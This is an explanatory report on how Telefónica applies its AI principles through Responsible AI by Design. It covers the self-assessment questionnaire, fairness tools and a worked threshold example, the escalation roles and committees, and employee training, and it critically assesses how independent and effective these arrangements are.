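# Telefónica's Responsible AI by Design: how the company puts its AI principles into practice

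## What is Responsible AI by Design, and why did Telefónica create it?

Responsible AI by Design is the method that Telefónica, a Spanish telecommunications group, uses to apply its ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) as its staff develop or buy products. The company announced the method and the principles in the same document in October 2018. Benjamins, Barbado and Sierra (2019) described the method's parts and the reasoning behind them in detail in *Responsible AI by Design in Practice*. All three worked for Telefónica, so this explanation of why the method exists comes from people who were building it. Lead author Richard Benjamins was once the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer, according to the business school Wharton in *Dr. Richard Benjamins discusses Telefónica's journey towards responsible AI*.

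### The company and its uses of AI

In 2019 Telefónica operated in 24 countries and had 127,000 employees, revenue of 52 billion and 343 million "accesses", the industry's word for customers' lines and connections. It is much smaller now. Its *Main data* page lists 82,655 employees at the end of 2025, revenue of €35,120 million for that year and operations in six countries as of March 2026.

Telefónica's *Consolidated Annual Report 2025* (2026) attributes the most recent drop in staff, from 100,870 a year earlier, mainly to the sale of the units in Argentina, Peru, Uruguay and Ecuador. The company has been leaving Spanish-speaking Latin America since 2019 to concentrate on Spain, the United Kingdom, Germany and Brazil, according to Buttermann's *Telefónica pulls out of its last Spanish-speaking markets in Latin America* (2025). In April 2026 it agreed to sell the Mexican business, which left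 only Venezuela without a buyer, according to Reuters' *Spain's Telefónica to sell Mexico business to consortium in $450 million deal*. The Mexican unit had still not changed hands on 3 December 2026, when Gutiérrez (2026) reported on its loss of customers in *Telefónica llega débil al cambio de dueño*. Nearly three quarters of employees worked in Brazil or Spain at the end of 2025, so a method designed for a company spread over 24 countries is now used in one that is much more concentrated.

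In an undated document on its approach to the responsible use of AI, written after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Telefónica lists four areas in which it uses the technology:

- improving its core business;
- dealing with customers, through digital assistants in apps, websites, call centres and shops;
- selling AI and data services to other companies;
- social projects, such as work on the pandemic.

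Telefónica says the last two areas always use anonymised and aggregated data. If so, the risks to identifiable customers lie mostly in the first two, which include Aura, the company's virtual assistant, and a system that Benjamins and colleagues describe for recommending a new handset to a particular customer.

### The problems the method was meant to prevent

Telefónica names three concerns: discrimination, conclusions that nobody can interpret, and a lack of openness about the personal data in use.

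Discrimination can arise without anyone intending it. An older kind of program follows a rule that a programmer wrote, but a machine-learning model takes its rule from past examples, called training data. Distortions in the examples tend to end up in the rule. Benjamins and colleagues list five ways this happens, taken from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. To tell them apart, suppose a phone company trains a model to predict which applicants for a contract will fail to pay.

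- *Skewed data*: the company gathered its records in a biased way, say from shops in a few districts only.
- *Tainted data*: it defined the problem or the labels badly, for instance by counting everyone who disputed a bill as a non-payer.
- *Limited features*: it holds so few facts about each applicant that the model misjudges some groups.
- *Unequal sample sizes*: it has thousands of records for one group and a few dozen for another, and the model makes more mistakes about the smaller group.
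- *Proxy features*: it removed ethnic origin from the data but kept the postcode, which in many cities says nearly the same thing.

The last of these defeats the most obvious remedy. Deleting the sensitive column leaves the information in place wherever other columns correlate with it.

Benjamins and colleagues also met a more basic objection inside the industry. They write that most people believe bias belongs to the process that produces the data and that nobody should alter it. Their example is the low share of women among engineering students. If that share is the sum of free choices, a model that reproduces it is merely accurate. They answer that society and its stereotypes shape those choices before anybody records them. This answers the claim that the data are neutral, but a company still has to judge how far to correct for the difference in a given product.

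The second concern is explainability, meaning that a person can find out how a system reached its result. This is easy with a small decision tree, which anyone can follow from question to question. Engineers call such models white boxes. A large neural network is a black box because people can't follow how it produces an answer. Companies use black boxes anyway because more complex models can be more precise, and Benjamins and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between explainability and precision that a developer has to face in each case.

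Accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether people should trust a model. In an example from image recognition research, a system sorts pictures into "cat" and "not a cat", and a technique highlights the pixels that most influenced the answer. If those pixels are not on the cat, people should not rely on the system, however often it is right. How much explanation is enough depends on the use, and *From AI Principles to Responsible AI*, a post on Telefónica's website, contrasts advertising with medical diagnosis.

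Telefónica also had a legal motive. Benjamins and colleagues cite Article 13 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". They conclude that explainability is compulsory in Europe whenever a product uses personal data. That reading is too broad, since the article ties the duty to automated decision-making, including profiling. The duty would still cover a model that refused phone contracts without human involvement.

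The third concern is that a customer who types a question into a chat window may not know that a machine is answering, which of their data it uses, or what else the company does with that data.

### What the 2018 principles commit the company to

Telefónica's Executive Committee approved the company's AI Principles in October 2018. The original text is Telefónica's *AI Principles of Telefonica* (2018). The principles apply in every market where Telefónica operates and along its whole value chain, according to Digital Watch's *Telefonica adopts ethical principles to guide its AI work*. Telefónica's *AI Principles* page now describes them as a code of conduct. They are promises to the company itself and to the public, and their exact wording matters because some are much firmer than others.

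Under its **Fair AI** principle, Telefónica "seeks to ensure" that its applications do not discriminate by race, ethnic origin, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability or any other personal condition. It promises to use technology to make biased training data less likely, and to consider the effect on people when its engineers tune a model's error rates. For example, a fraud detector can miss a fraudster or block an honest customer, and the model with the fewest errors overall may still make too many of the more harmful kind.

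**Transparent and explainable AI.** The company promises to state what kind of data a system uses and for what purpose, and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. It also promises to understand the logic behind decisions that significantly affect people's lives, even when the technology is someone else's. This is probably the most demanding promise in the document, because a company that buys a black-box product often has no way to find out how it reaches its decisions.

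Under the principle of **human-centric AI**, AI systems should always stay under human control, and their use should in no way harm human rights or the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Telefónica is also concerned about fake news, technology addiction and the reinforcement of social bias, but it commits only to "working towards" avoiding them, as far as they are within its control.

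**Privacy and security by design.** This principle adds little new. It refers to the company's existing privacy policy and to two established procedures, Privacy by Design and Security by Design, under which developers address privacy and security from the start of a project.

**Partners and third parties.** When Telefónica delivers an AI product to customers together with a partner, it reserves the contractual right to verify what suppliers have declared about the logic and data they use, but it doesn't commit to doing so. Later summaries omit this distinction. Telefónica's infographic *Our Artificial Intelligence Principles* states, "We confirm the veracity of the logic and the data used by the suppliers," which is more than the 2018 text promises.

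### What the principles left out

The principles do not cover safety or robustness, meaning whether a system keeps working properly under errors, attacks or unusual conditions. Benjamins and colleagues wanted to include only issues that are specific to AI and matter to a telecoms company. They argue that safety and robustness are vital to running mobile antennas, but that this has nothing specifically to do with AI.

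The argument is weaker for robustness than for safety, as an example from the paper's discussion of security shows. Researchers changed a stop sign too slightly for people to notice, and a vision system of the kind used in self-driving cars mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Machine-learning models fail in this way, but ordinary software generally does not. The paper treats this as a security problem, but a product team reading only the principles would find no mention of it.

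They also left out the effect of AI on jobs, legal liability, malicious use and warfare, which they regard as matters for governments and international institutions. That is easy to accept for liability and warfare, but jobs are harder to leave entirely to others, since a company decides how far to automate its call centres. Telefónica treats part of the jobs question as its own in its annual report for 2025, which lists new skill requirements caused by rapid technological change as a risk for its workforce and describes retraining programmes.

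The ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which an expert group wrote for the European Commission, appeared in April 2019, six months after Telefónica's principles. Four of the guidelines' seven requirements have a close counterpart at Telefónica: human agency and oversight, privacy and data governance, transparency, and non-discrimination and fairness. Technical robustness and safety has none, for the reasons above. Accountability is not among the principles because Benjamins and colleagues placed it in the method's governance model, where named people answer for a product. Societal and environmental wellbeing was only partly matched, by the reference to the Sustainable Development Goals, until Telefónica added an environmental principle in the later revision it presents in *We have updated our artificial intelligence principles*.

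### From principles to a method

Google, IBM, Microsoft and Deutsche Telekom had published AI principles as well. Declaring how a company will use AI is one thing, as Telefónica puts it in its post on the subject, and carrying that out across a large multinational is another. In 2019 Benjamins and colleagues found wide agreement on what could go wrong with AI and very little published experience of what a company should do about it. Responsible AI by Design was their answer, and they modelled it on the two procedures the company already had for privacy and security. It has five ingredients:

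- the AI Principles, which set the values and the limits;
- questions and checkpoints, which make sure that a team has considered every principle;
- technical tools, which help the team to answer some of the questions and to repair faults;
- training, both technical and non-technical;
- a governance model, which settles who is responsible for what.

Each part depends on the others. A product manager usually can't answer a question about discrimination by looking at the product. Someone with enough training to read the output has to run a tool over the model's results, group by group. If the output is worrying and the team doesn't know what to do, someone else has to take the case on. Benjamins and colleagues write that without the tools it is very hard to make justifiable statements about fairness or explainability. They also chose to begin with self-assessment by the people in charge of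 each product, with support for doubtful cases, rather than with a committee that approves everything.

Setting up Responsible AI by Design involved the engineering, security, legal, business, IT, human resources and procurement departments, with the backing of top management. Procurement matters because much of the AI a company uses comes from outside.

Responsible AI by Design is also part of a larger method, Responsibility by Design, which Telefónica uses internally to check that a product or service meets the company's ethical and sustainability standards, from the first development work to delivery. Bolufer de Francia, in *Responsibility by Design*, describes two pillars. One covers a product's impact on people and the environment. The other, design ethics, covers the company's commitment to customers and its use of data and AI, and includes Responsible AI by Design. A manager therefore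 gets the questions about AI as part of a wider review that also covers accessibility and ecodesign, among other things. Telefónica put more than 40 products and services through the wider review in 2022 and aimed to reach all of them by 2025. Bolufer de Francia doesn't say how many of those reviewed in 2022 used AI, so the figure doesn't show how often teams applied the AI method.

The 2019 paper uses the name Responsible AI by Design for all five ingredients, but a later, undated Telefónica document uses it only for the day-to-day part, which consists of the training, the questionnaire and the tools. The later document treats the principles as a "strategic model" and the division of responsibilities as an "organizational and relational model". The contents are much the same in both documents.

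The main dates are these:

- **October 2018:** Telefónica adopts the AI Principles and announces the method.
- **2019:** Benjamins, Barbado and Sierra publish their description of it.
- **2022:** Telefónica runs an internal pilot.
- **December 2023:** An internal regulation makes the AI Governance Model binding on the whole group.
- **June 2024:** Telefónica revises the AI Principles.

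## How does a product team assess its own AI system?

The assessment starts with an online form of 12 questions, which together cover all the AI Principles. The manager responsible for a product that uses AI or big data fills it in during the design phase, whether the company is developing the system or buying it. AI experts drew up the questions with human rights experts, according to Benjamins (2020), in *Towards organizational guidelines for the responsible use of AI*. Telefónica's undated description of its approach sets out the procedure:

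1. The manager answers the questions, in Spanish or English.
2. Telefónica logs the completed form "for inspection, statistics and actions if so required".
3. The manager receives an email with a copy of the answers, any recommendations, and a note of issues to resolve or revisit later.
4. A manager who still has doubts about possible harm takes them to the RAI Champion, an employee who advises the business unit on responsible AI, and from there the case can go higher.

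The form includes recommendations, so a Telefónica manager who finds a problem should also get some advice on what to do about it. Benjamins notes that the checklist from the European Commission's expert group, by contrast, contains only questions.

For privacy and security, the form refers the manager to the data protection officer, who oversees compliance with data protection law, and to the chief information security officer. Telefónica treats these issues separately because every digital system raises them. A completed AI form therefore doesn't show that the product handles personal data properly.

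The design phase is a good time to ask these questions because changes are still easy to make, but the team can't answer all of them yet. It can't, for example, measure the error rates of a model it hasn't trained. Product managers and developers therefore complete the form again in later phases of the product's life, according to OdiseIA's *GuIA de buenas prácticas en el uso de la inteligencia artificial ética*, a Spanish guide from February 2022. This is largely the company's own account, since Telefónica took part in the guide and its prologue credits Benjamins with helping to make it possible.

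By February 2023 there was also a larger form for Responsibility by Design, the wider product review. *Product and service sustainability assessments* (Muelas Plaza, Ortín Córdoba and colleagues, 2023), written by consultants at the firm Kreab with two contributors from Telefónica, describes it as a 60-question assessment. Managers complete its AI section only if their product uses AI algorithms. The paper doesn't specify whether this section consists of the original 12 questions.

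The larger form also includes a score. Telefónica weights the answers and sorts products into three bands: best practice, responsible, and below the minimum. A product in the lowest band needs substantial changes before it can join the portfolio, and its manager must redo the questionnaire after making them. Answers about AI and the treatment of customers count towards the same axis of the score. Depending on the weights, which Muelas Plaza and colleagues don't give, clear contracts and good customer service might make up for weak answers about a product's algorithm.

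### What a manager has to find out

Benjamins and colleagues set out the original questions in a table, principle by principle. The principles, and the training and tools that Telefónica assigned to them, indicate the subjects of the questions, though not their wording:

- **Fair AI:** whether the training data are biased against a protected group, whether an ordinary variable such as postcode or education level stands in for a sensitive one, and whether the model's results differ between groups.
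- **Transparent and explainable AI:** which data the product uses and why, whether customers know that they are dealing with a machine, and how well anyone can explain its conclusions.
- **Human-centric AI:** the product's likely effect on society and human rights.
- **Privacy and security by design:** whatever the two specialist officers require.
- **Partners and third parties:** what a supplier can show about the logic and data of its system.

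A product team can do some of this assessment with only general training. For example, a manager can estimate a chatbot's social impact without writing code. In a late 2018 post, Telefónica wrote that training was the only feasible option for most of the questions because so few tools existed.

A team can't answer other questions, particularly those about fairness, without tools. A combination of postcode, handset and calling pattern may be a proxy for ethnic origin, and nobody will spot that by reading 60 columns of customer data. A program can find it, but only if it has some data on ethnic origin to compare the columns with. Every check that compares groups has the same problem, because a company can't calculate how its model treats each group if it has never recorded who belongs to which.

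### The tools Telefónica described in 2019

**Luca Ethics** was Telefónica's tool for finding and reducing bias in classification models, which sort cases into categories such as "accept" and "refuse". It first measured bias in several ways, including differences between groups in overall acceptance rates and error rates. It then adjusted each group's threshold, the score above which the model accepts someone, to meet a criterion called equal opportunity while keeping the model as accurate as possible.

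Engineers can also intervene earlier, by reweighting the training examples before training or adding a fairness constraint during it. Benjamins and colleagues write that these earlier methods perform better, but a team can adjust thresholds on an existing model without changing the model or its data.

Telefónica used **Spectra** to anonymise data. Deleting names is rarely enough, because a few remaining details, such as a postcode, a date of birth and a handset model, can often identify a person. The company paired Spectra with a patented tool meant to prevent such re-identification. The 2019 paper gives no test results for either.

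**The handset recommender** used market research on how people value different features, along with contextual bandits, a technique in which a program tries out recommendations and learns which ones work for which kind of customer. It then generated a short plain-language explanation that named the features behind the suggestion. That kind of explanation suits a customer better than an engineer or a regulator, and Benjamins and colleagues acknowledge that most explanation tools give everyone the same type of explanation.

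They also mention Luca Comms, which looked for anomalies in a company's communications data and could explain why an item was unusual, and a "transparency center" where users of the virtual assistant Aura could see and control their personal data. Telefónica also used outside software. Benjamins names IBM's AI Fairness 360, for detecting and reducing bias, and Microsoft's InterpretML, for explaining models.

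It is unclear whether Luca Ethics, Spectra or the recommender's explanation feature is still in use. Telefónica's undated description, written after the COVID-19 pandemic began, lists in-house tools for anonymisation and for detecting discrimination. These match Spectra and Luca Ethics in function but not in name. OdiseIA reports that LUCA, the business unit for client data projects, had become part of Telefónica Tech by February 2022. That may explain why a product name would disappear, but it doesn't show what happened to the software.

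### A worked example of adjusting the threshold

In this example, which uses invented figures, a phone company's model decides who gets a contract. The applicants fall into two groups, each with 100 people who would pay their bills (the qualified) and 100 who would not (the unqualified). At first the model applies the same threshold to everyone. The company then lowers it for the second group only.

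| | First group | Second group, shared threshold | Second group, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 18 of 100 |
| All applicants accepted | 90 of 200 (45%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 98 of 200 (49%) |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 80 of 90 (89%) | 60 of 70 (86%) | 80 of 98 (82%) |

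Equal opportunity means that qualified people have the same chance of acceptance in either group. The shared threshold fails this test because it accepts 80% of qualified people in one group and 60% in the other. The lower threshold passes the test and also reduces the model's total mistakes from 80 to 68, because it accepts 20 more qualified people and only 8 more unqualified ones.

But false acceptances, which were equal before, are now 10 in the first group and 18 in the second. These mistakes are harmful because some people wrongly accepted for phone contracts will end up in debt. The second group's overall acceptance rate has risen from 35% to 49%, slightly above the first group's, which is still 45%.

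Benjamins and colleagues discuss three broader criteria of fairness between groups:

- *Independence*: the model accepts the same share of each group.
- *Separation*: it accepts the same share of the qualified people in each group, and also the same share of the unqualified. Equal opportunity is the first half of this.
- *Sufficiency*: those it accepts are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they come from.

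After the adjustment, the model in the example meets equal opportunity but none of these three criteria. Benjamins and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that no model can meet all three at once. In the example, the groups have equal shares of qualified people, so a model that accepted 80 qualified and 10 unqualified people from each would meet every criterion. The example's model falls short because it is worse at telling qualified from unqualified people in the second group. Lowering the threshold doesn't fix that, though better data might.

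The conflict becomes unavoidable when the groups contain different shares of qualified people. Suppose the second group has 50 qualified and 150 unqualified people, and the model accepts 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in both groups, so separation holds. The model then accepts 40 + 15 = 55 people from the second group, or 27.5%, compared with 45% of the first group. Only 73% of those 55 people are qualified, compared with 89% of those accepted from the first group.

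The general reason is algebraic. Let *q* be the share of a group that is qualified, *t* the share of qualified people the model accepts, and *f* the share of unqualified people it accepts. Separation makes *t* and *f* the same in both groups. Overall acceptance is then *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*. If *q* differs between the groups, their overall acceptance rates can be equal only when *t* = *f*, so the model accepts qualified and unqualified people at the same rate. The share of accepted people who are qualified is *qt* divided by overall acceptance, and it can be equal across the groups only when *f* = 0, so the model never accepts an unqualified person. A model that met both conditions would accept nobody, because *t* and *f* would both be 0.

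A tool can calculate the figures for each option, but the team has to choose which kind of unfairness matters most in its product. Luca Ethics used equal opportunity as its target, which makes sense if wrongly refusing people is the main harm, but not if wrongly accepting them is worse. Separate thresholds for different groups also mean that two applicants with the same score can get different decisions, which may itself be unlawful discrimination in some settings.

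### Should the team be its own judge?

Telefónica left that choice, in most cases, to the people responsible for the product. Its main argument was speed. In the 2018 post, Telefónica rejected "control by committee" because it would "stifle progress in an area where speed is essential". Benjamins and colleagues accept that their own method may slow a product down slightly, but they expect it to improve public acceptance and lower the risk of harmful mistakes.

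The other arguments concern the staff. Employees who have to think through the questions themselves learn to recognise problems, and Telefónica expected this to motivate them more than limits imposed by a committee. It also hoped they would form good habits before any regulation arrived. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey that Benjamins and Barbado co-wrote, takes a similar view, reserving committees for specific but important issues.

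These arguments are plausible, but none of the three texts compares self-assessment with committee approval, so it's hard to know how much time Telefónica saved or what it missed. Self-control was also meant "as a start" for what was then an "early stage", when there was no AI law to comply with. Under the current model, business areas still categorise their own AI systems, according to Telefónica's page on its governance framework. But the AI ethics and compliance teams are responsible for making sure the model works as intended, as an employee explains in Telefónica's *What is responsible AI*.

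The main objection is that the team is judging its own product. In the original procedure, a case goes further only if the manager has doubts, and a manager might have none because of ignorance or self-interest. Someone who has never heard of proxy variables will see nothing wrong with using a postcode, and the person filling in the form usually wants to launch the product, perhaps by a certain date. Training can help with ignorance but does much less to counter self-interest.

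In *Responsible artificial intelligence*, a blog post on the value of dissent, Telefónica writes that the most costly mistakes tend to happen when nobody questions prevailing decisions, and that very homogeneous teams can overlook risks. A product team with a shared deadline is a fairly good example of such a group.

A few changes to the form can reduce the problem. *The AI Ethics Playbook* (2022), written by the mobile operators' association GSMA with a group of its members, recommends that a group answer the questionnaire even if one person is ultimately responsible. This helps most if the group includes someone who doesn't depend on the launch. More detailed questions would also help, because it's easier to give a comfortable answer to a broad question. Lee, Perera and colleagues (2024), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, built a bank of questions on AI risk, with detailed questions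 under general ones. In Telefónica's 2023 assessment, a low score forces changes even if the manager has no doubts, but the score is still based on answers from the people responsible for the product.

If a product turns out to discriminate, an investigator can use the log to see what the manager declared and when. A manager who knows this may answer more carefully. The statistics could also reveal a business unit that has assessed 30 products and never reported a concern. But the log can't show whether an answer was true. A manager who wrongly believes that a model is fair leaves the same record as one who has tested it, unless the form also requires the test results. GSMA's own questionnaire includes an optional space for evidence.

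Telefónica's description provides for inspection of the log but does not say who inspects it, how often, or whether they check forms that raised no concerns. Those forms matter most for this objection, because the manager may have missed problems or chosen not to mention them. An inspector from outside the team could catch such problems by picking some of these forms at random and rerunning the fairness tests.

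## Who handles doubtful cases, and how are employees trained?

Telefónica's first procedure for doubtful cases had three levels. The company called it "self-responsibility" with "on-demand escalation". Telefónica sets out the steps in its undated description:

1. A product manager or developer who still has doubts after completing the questionnaire discusses them with the RAI Champion, the single point of contact for questions about AI and ethics.
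2. If the champion can't resolve the doubt, the case goes automatically to experts from several departments, whom the company has chosen in advance. They try to solve the problem together with the manager.
3. If the case could damage the company's reputation, it goes to the Responsible Business Office, which brings together the global directors of all the relevant departments.

Suppose a team is building a model that decides who may buy a handset in instalments, and the manager notices that it refuses far more people in some districts than in others. The champion might recognise postcode as a possible proxy for ethnic origin. If removing postcode makes the model much less accurate, the manager may not want to remove it, and the case goes to the experts. A lawyer in the group can judge whether the difference in treatment is lawful, and a data scientist can test whether other information could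 replace postcode without making the model much less accurate.

### What a reputational trigger can miss

The last step, involving the directors, depends on the risk to the company, which can differ from the risk to customers. In the handset example, each refused applicant sees only their own refusal, so the pattern may never become public. If the experts expect it to stay hidden, they have no reputational reason to involve the directors, however many people the model refuses unfairly. A chatbot that gives a journalist one offensive answer could come to the directors' attention much sooner.

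Benjamins has described criteria that would work better. In *Richard Benjamins*, a page of his expert panel answers in MIT Sloan Management Review, he says that responsible AI programmes make teams consider how severe, widespread and likely the consequences of a failure would be. Telefónica could use these criteria to decide which cases to send to the directors, whether or not the cases were likely to become public.

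In the company's defence, global directors can't consider every doubtful product, and serious harm to many customers often becomes a scandal. The questionnaire also covers human rights risks, so the experts should see some cases that don't threaten the company's reputation. But Telefónica's description doesn't specify who decides such a case if the experts and the manager disagree.

### From the pilot to the current roles

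It's unclear how much of this procedure was in use before 2022. In 2020, Benjamins presented the champion as a new role the company had identified, but Telefónica again listed RAI Champions among the "new roles" in its 2022 pilot. The pilot also tested an ethics expert group, an AI Office and a method for evaluating products. One participant, the engineer Moya García, dates the pilot from 2021 in an online CV.

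Telefónica doesn't explain what the AI Office did. The office may have been the kind of central team Benjamins describes in *Managing RAI Requires a Central Team* (MIT Sloan Management Review). Such a team makes sure business units understand and follow the governance model, works with departments such as legal and security, and supports the ethics committee.

The internal regulation of 1 December 2023 made the AI Governance Model binding on the group's companies and employees. Business areas must categorise the AI systems they develop, buy, use or sell, and put the requirements into practice. Ethics experts join in decisions where needed, and the group's Compliance areas manage the governance model. Telefónica planned to introduce all this gradually. The slides for its *Beyond automation responsible AI in business unveiled* (2024) list the RAI Champion, an AI ethics committee and the AI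 Office as new roles.

Benjamins was Chief Responsible AI Officer until March 2024, according to his World Economic Forum profile. He had suggested in his panel answers that such a post could be temporary, and that its main mission was to get the whole company to work on responsible AI.

In its annual report for 2025, Telefónica describes a specialist team in its Digital Innovation unit called AI Coordination. The team monitors the AI Business Owners, the people in each business area who are responsible for making sure an AI use case meets the requirements. Violeta Alburquerque, who works in the AI Ethics team, says her team oversees the model together with Global Compliance. She says it also manages the risk analysis of AI use cases and gives business units a list of measures to reduce the risks. AI Coordination and AI Ethics are probably the same team, though Telefónica doesn't say so.

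| Function | First procedure | 2022 pilot | Since December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice within the business unit | RAI Champion | RAI Champions | RAI Champions |
| Expert opinion on difficult cases | Experts from several departments | Ethics expert group | Ethics experts; AI ethics committee in the 2024 slides |
| Central management | Not specified | AI Office | Compliance; AI Office in the 2024 slides; AI Coordination in the 2025 report |
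| Final decision | Responsible Business Office, if reputation is at risk | Not specified | Not specified |

The main gap is in the last row. In its account of the 2023 regulation, Telefónica doesn't mention the Responsible Business Office or name another body that makes the final decision.

Telefónica's current page on the AI Governance Model includes an organisation chart, but the chart's text description is poor evidence of who decides doubtful AI cases. The description, in Spanish on an otherwise English page, lists four levels, none of them specific to AI. From the bottom up, they are each area's compliance officer and data delegate, a technical data protection function, the area's privacy committee, and an executive committee or "informal" governing body. Telefónica may have reused a text about privacy by mistake, or it may send AI cases to these bodies.

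Either explanation is plausible because the two systems are closely related. In *Data protection*, Muñoz Marcos says his job as Telefónica's Data Protection Technical Director includes managing the governance of both personal data and AI, and that the company applies lessons from the first to the second. Raúl Avedillo is responsible for digitalising both the global data protection office and the group's AI governance, according to his Telefónica author page.

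This arrangement gives AI governance experienced staff and procedures that already work across countries. The risk is that the company will treat AI problems as data problems, even though a model can use personal data lawfully and still make far more mistakes about one group of customers than another.

### What an RAI Champion does

Champions work within product and service areas. They advise their colleagues, monitor the area's AI use cases and must make sure people there use AI responsibly. Someone can be a champion alongside another job, and two champions with very different jobs show how much that other job can affect their work as champions.

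Javier Sáez Tovar is the champion at Telefónica Tech, the unit that sells digital services to other companies. Alburquerque praises his "legal vision" and proactivity. According to his entry in The Org, an online directory, he has been the unit's chief legal counsel since 2020 and specialises in areas such as big data and AI. A lawyer is well placed to notice that a contract gives Telefónica no right to check a supplier's claims, or that a planned use of data is unlawful, but may need a data scientist to find out whether a model treats two groups differently.

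Moya García has the opposite strengths. According to the CV, this champion leads the design and deployment of AI software at Telefónica Innovación Digital, has worked on the handset recommender and on credit risk models, and wrote XAIoGraphs, an open-source library for explaining classification models and examining their fairness. That experience should help in finding technical faults. The CV also describes the champion's task as "ensuring and auditing" that all the products developed in the area comply with the AI Principles and the EU AI Act. Someone who both leads AI development and audits products in the same area may have to judge their own work.

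A lawyer who acts as a champion is less involved in the design but still works for the business that wants to sell the product. Telefónica could reduce this conflict of interest by having champions from different units check each other's products.

### Committees that give permission and committees that take up problems

In an April 2024 podcast interview, Benjamins distinguished permission-based from problem-based ethics committees, according to the summary in The Road to Accountable AI's *Richard Benjamins* (2024). As the names suggest, a team needs approval from a permission-based committee before it can go ahead, while a problem-based committee considers only the cases people bring to it. Telefónica's group of experts was clearly the second kind.

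The choice between requiring permission for every project and reviewing only problem cases depends partly on the committee's time. If a company has 200 AI projects and its committee can examine only 20 properly, requiring permission for all 200 means either a long queue or superficial approval. A problem-based committee can spend its time on the 20 hardest cases, which makes sense when experts are scarce. Benjamins also discussed the scarcity of AI ethics expertise in the interview. As with self-assessment, the weakness is that someone has to recognise the hardest cases first.

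Telefónica's current model is somewhere between the two. The company says it identifies the AI solutions in use across the group, assesses their risks and checks that systems meet the requirements before deployment. So a use case should get some scrutiny even if its manager has no doubts, but the ethics experts still handle only selected cases.

### How independent are these bodies?

The AI Business Owners and the champions are part of the business, so they have little independence from it. The experts came from several departments, which should have made it harder for one product team to dominate the discussion, but their task was to find a solution with the manager, and Telefónica doesn't describe them as having the power to refuse a product. The global directors in the Responsible Business Office presumably had enough authority to stop one, but they were also senior managers of the company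 whose reputation they were protecting.

Compliance is more independent. Its head, the Chief Compliance Officer, reports to the Board of Directors through the board's Audit and Control Committee, and only the board can appoint or dismiss them, according to Telefónica's annual report for 2025. This protects Compliance from pressure from a business director who wants a quick launch. However, the compliance programme mainly concerns integrity and corruption, and AI appears last in a footnote listing 11 other subjects that Compliance covers.

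AI Coordination has more specialised knowledge but is less independent. It belongs to Digital Innovation, which also develops AI products, including those Moya García works on. The team may therefore have to criticise colleagues who share its budget and senior managers. Working with Compliance could offset this, but only if Compliance can overrule Digital Innovation, and Telefónica doesn't explain what happens when the two disagree.

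Employees can also report suspected breaches of the law or of internal regulations without going through their manager, by using Telefónica's Whistleblowing Channel. The channel accepts anonymous reports and is managed by the Chief Compliance Officer. Because AI governance became an internal regulation in December 2023, employees should be able to use the channel to report a team that hides a use case or ignores a required measure. The channel received 905 complaints of all kinds in 2025. In its post on the value of dissent, Telefónica encourages employees to question AI decisions but doesn't mention this channel or any other.

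Telefónica forbids retaliation against people who use the channel, but employees may stay silent for other reasons. Ravit Dotan argued in another episode of The Road to Accountable AI that companies often put AI ethics in separate teams without power or resources, and that their incentives discourage engineers from raising concerns. She was speaking about companies in general, but a launch date could discourage Telefónica's engineers in the same way.

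*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), an interview study of people who work on responsible AI in companies, found that they valued being able to escalate issues to management, which Telefónica's procedure allowed. Some also wanted structures that would let outsiders critically examine their companies' work. Telefónica's descriptions of its experts and committees don't mention any outside members.

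### Has any of them stopped a product?

In its accounts of these roles, Telefónica doesn't name any product that these bodies stopped, delayed or sent back, or say how many cases reached the experts or the directors. Teams may fix problems early, few cases may be escalated, or the company may keep such decisions confidential. An anonymised count of cases, with the outcome of each, would help outsiders tell these possibilities apart.

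Benjamins says in his panel answers that detecting a possible failure doesn't guarantee that an organisation will act on it, "especially when the 'failure' is beneficial for the business model". The instalment model could be such a case, since refusing whole districts may reduce unpaid bills.

He is less consistent about what should happen then. In one answer, he says a company should keep a product out of production if it can't mitigate the problem. In another, he says only that the company must make an explicit, risk-based decision on whether to continue. The second rule allows a harmful product to go ahead as long as someone formally accepts the risk, so it matters a great deal who makes that decision.

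### The early courses

The escalation procedure depends on employees who can recognise a problem. Telefónica therefore created online courses on AI and ethics and offered them to all employees in Spanish, English and Portuguese. Depending on their profile, employees could take a short version with three 10-minute modules or a full version with six modules that took about an hour. Business units that used AI also took part in workshops about the governance model, and the intranet had a mini-guide to applying the AI Principles.

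The half-hour course is long enough to teach someone that a postcode can stand in for ethnic origin, but too short to teach them how to test for this or how to choose between conflicting definitions of fairness. It could prepare a manager to recognize a doubtful case, but they would still need a champion or an expert to resolve it.

### Training today

Telefónica now describes a company-wide plan that it wants to reach everyone from the Board of Directors to the design teams. It includes:

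- general courses for all employees on AI, the company's code of conduct and the governance model;
- sessions for business areas on creating AI products responsibly, from the first idea to deployment, and in line with the EU AI Act;
- a programme for RAI Champions on the technical and ethical aspects of AI;
- a guide for all employees on using generative AI in their daily work;
- a guide for business areas on developing products and services with AI.

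The guide to generative AI reflects the biggest change since the early courses, which is that more employees now need training. In 2019 the need was greatest among those who built or bought AI systems. Now an employee in any department may use a chatbot to draft a letter or summarise a contract, and Alburquerque warns that its answers can be inaccurate or biased. In 2025 the company also added an AI category to its ESG Academy, an internal collection of courses, webinars and articles on sustainability. It plans more specialised training on technical controls that detect and reduce AI risks, which would address the main weakness of a half-hour course.

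Telefónica doesn't say how many people have taken any of its AI courses. The closest figure is for its course on the company's Responsible Business Principles, which 73,957 employees completed in 2025. That equals about 89% of the workforce at the end of the year, though some of those employees may have left by then. An earlier edition, valid for three years from 2022, reached 90,725. The course covers the responsible use of technology as one topic among many, including human rights, the environment and suppliers, and may not have covered AI.

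Telefónica also does not say whether the AI courses are compulsory. The same annual report calls the business principles course mandatory and mentions several mandatory privacy courses, but describes the general AI courses only as "aimed at all employees". *Training and Awareness*, Telefónica's current web page on AI training, lists the aims but gives no numbers or requirements. This information matters more now that the EU AI Act also covers staff's knowledge of AI. The most useful figure would be the share of AI Business Owners and champions who have completed their training, since the company relies on them to notice problems in particular use cases.

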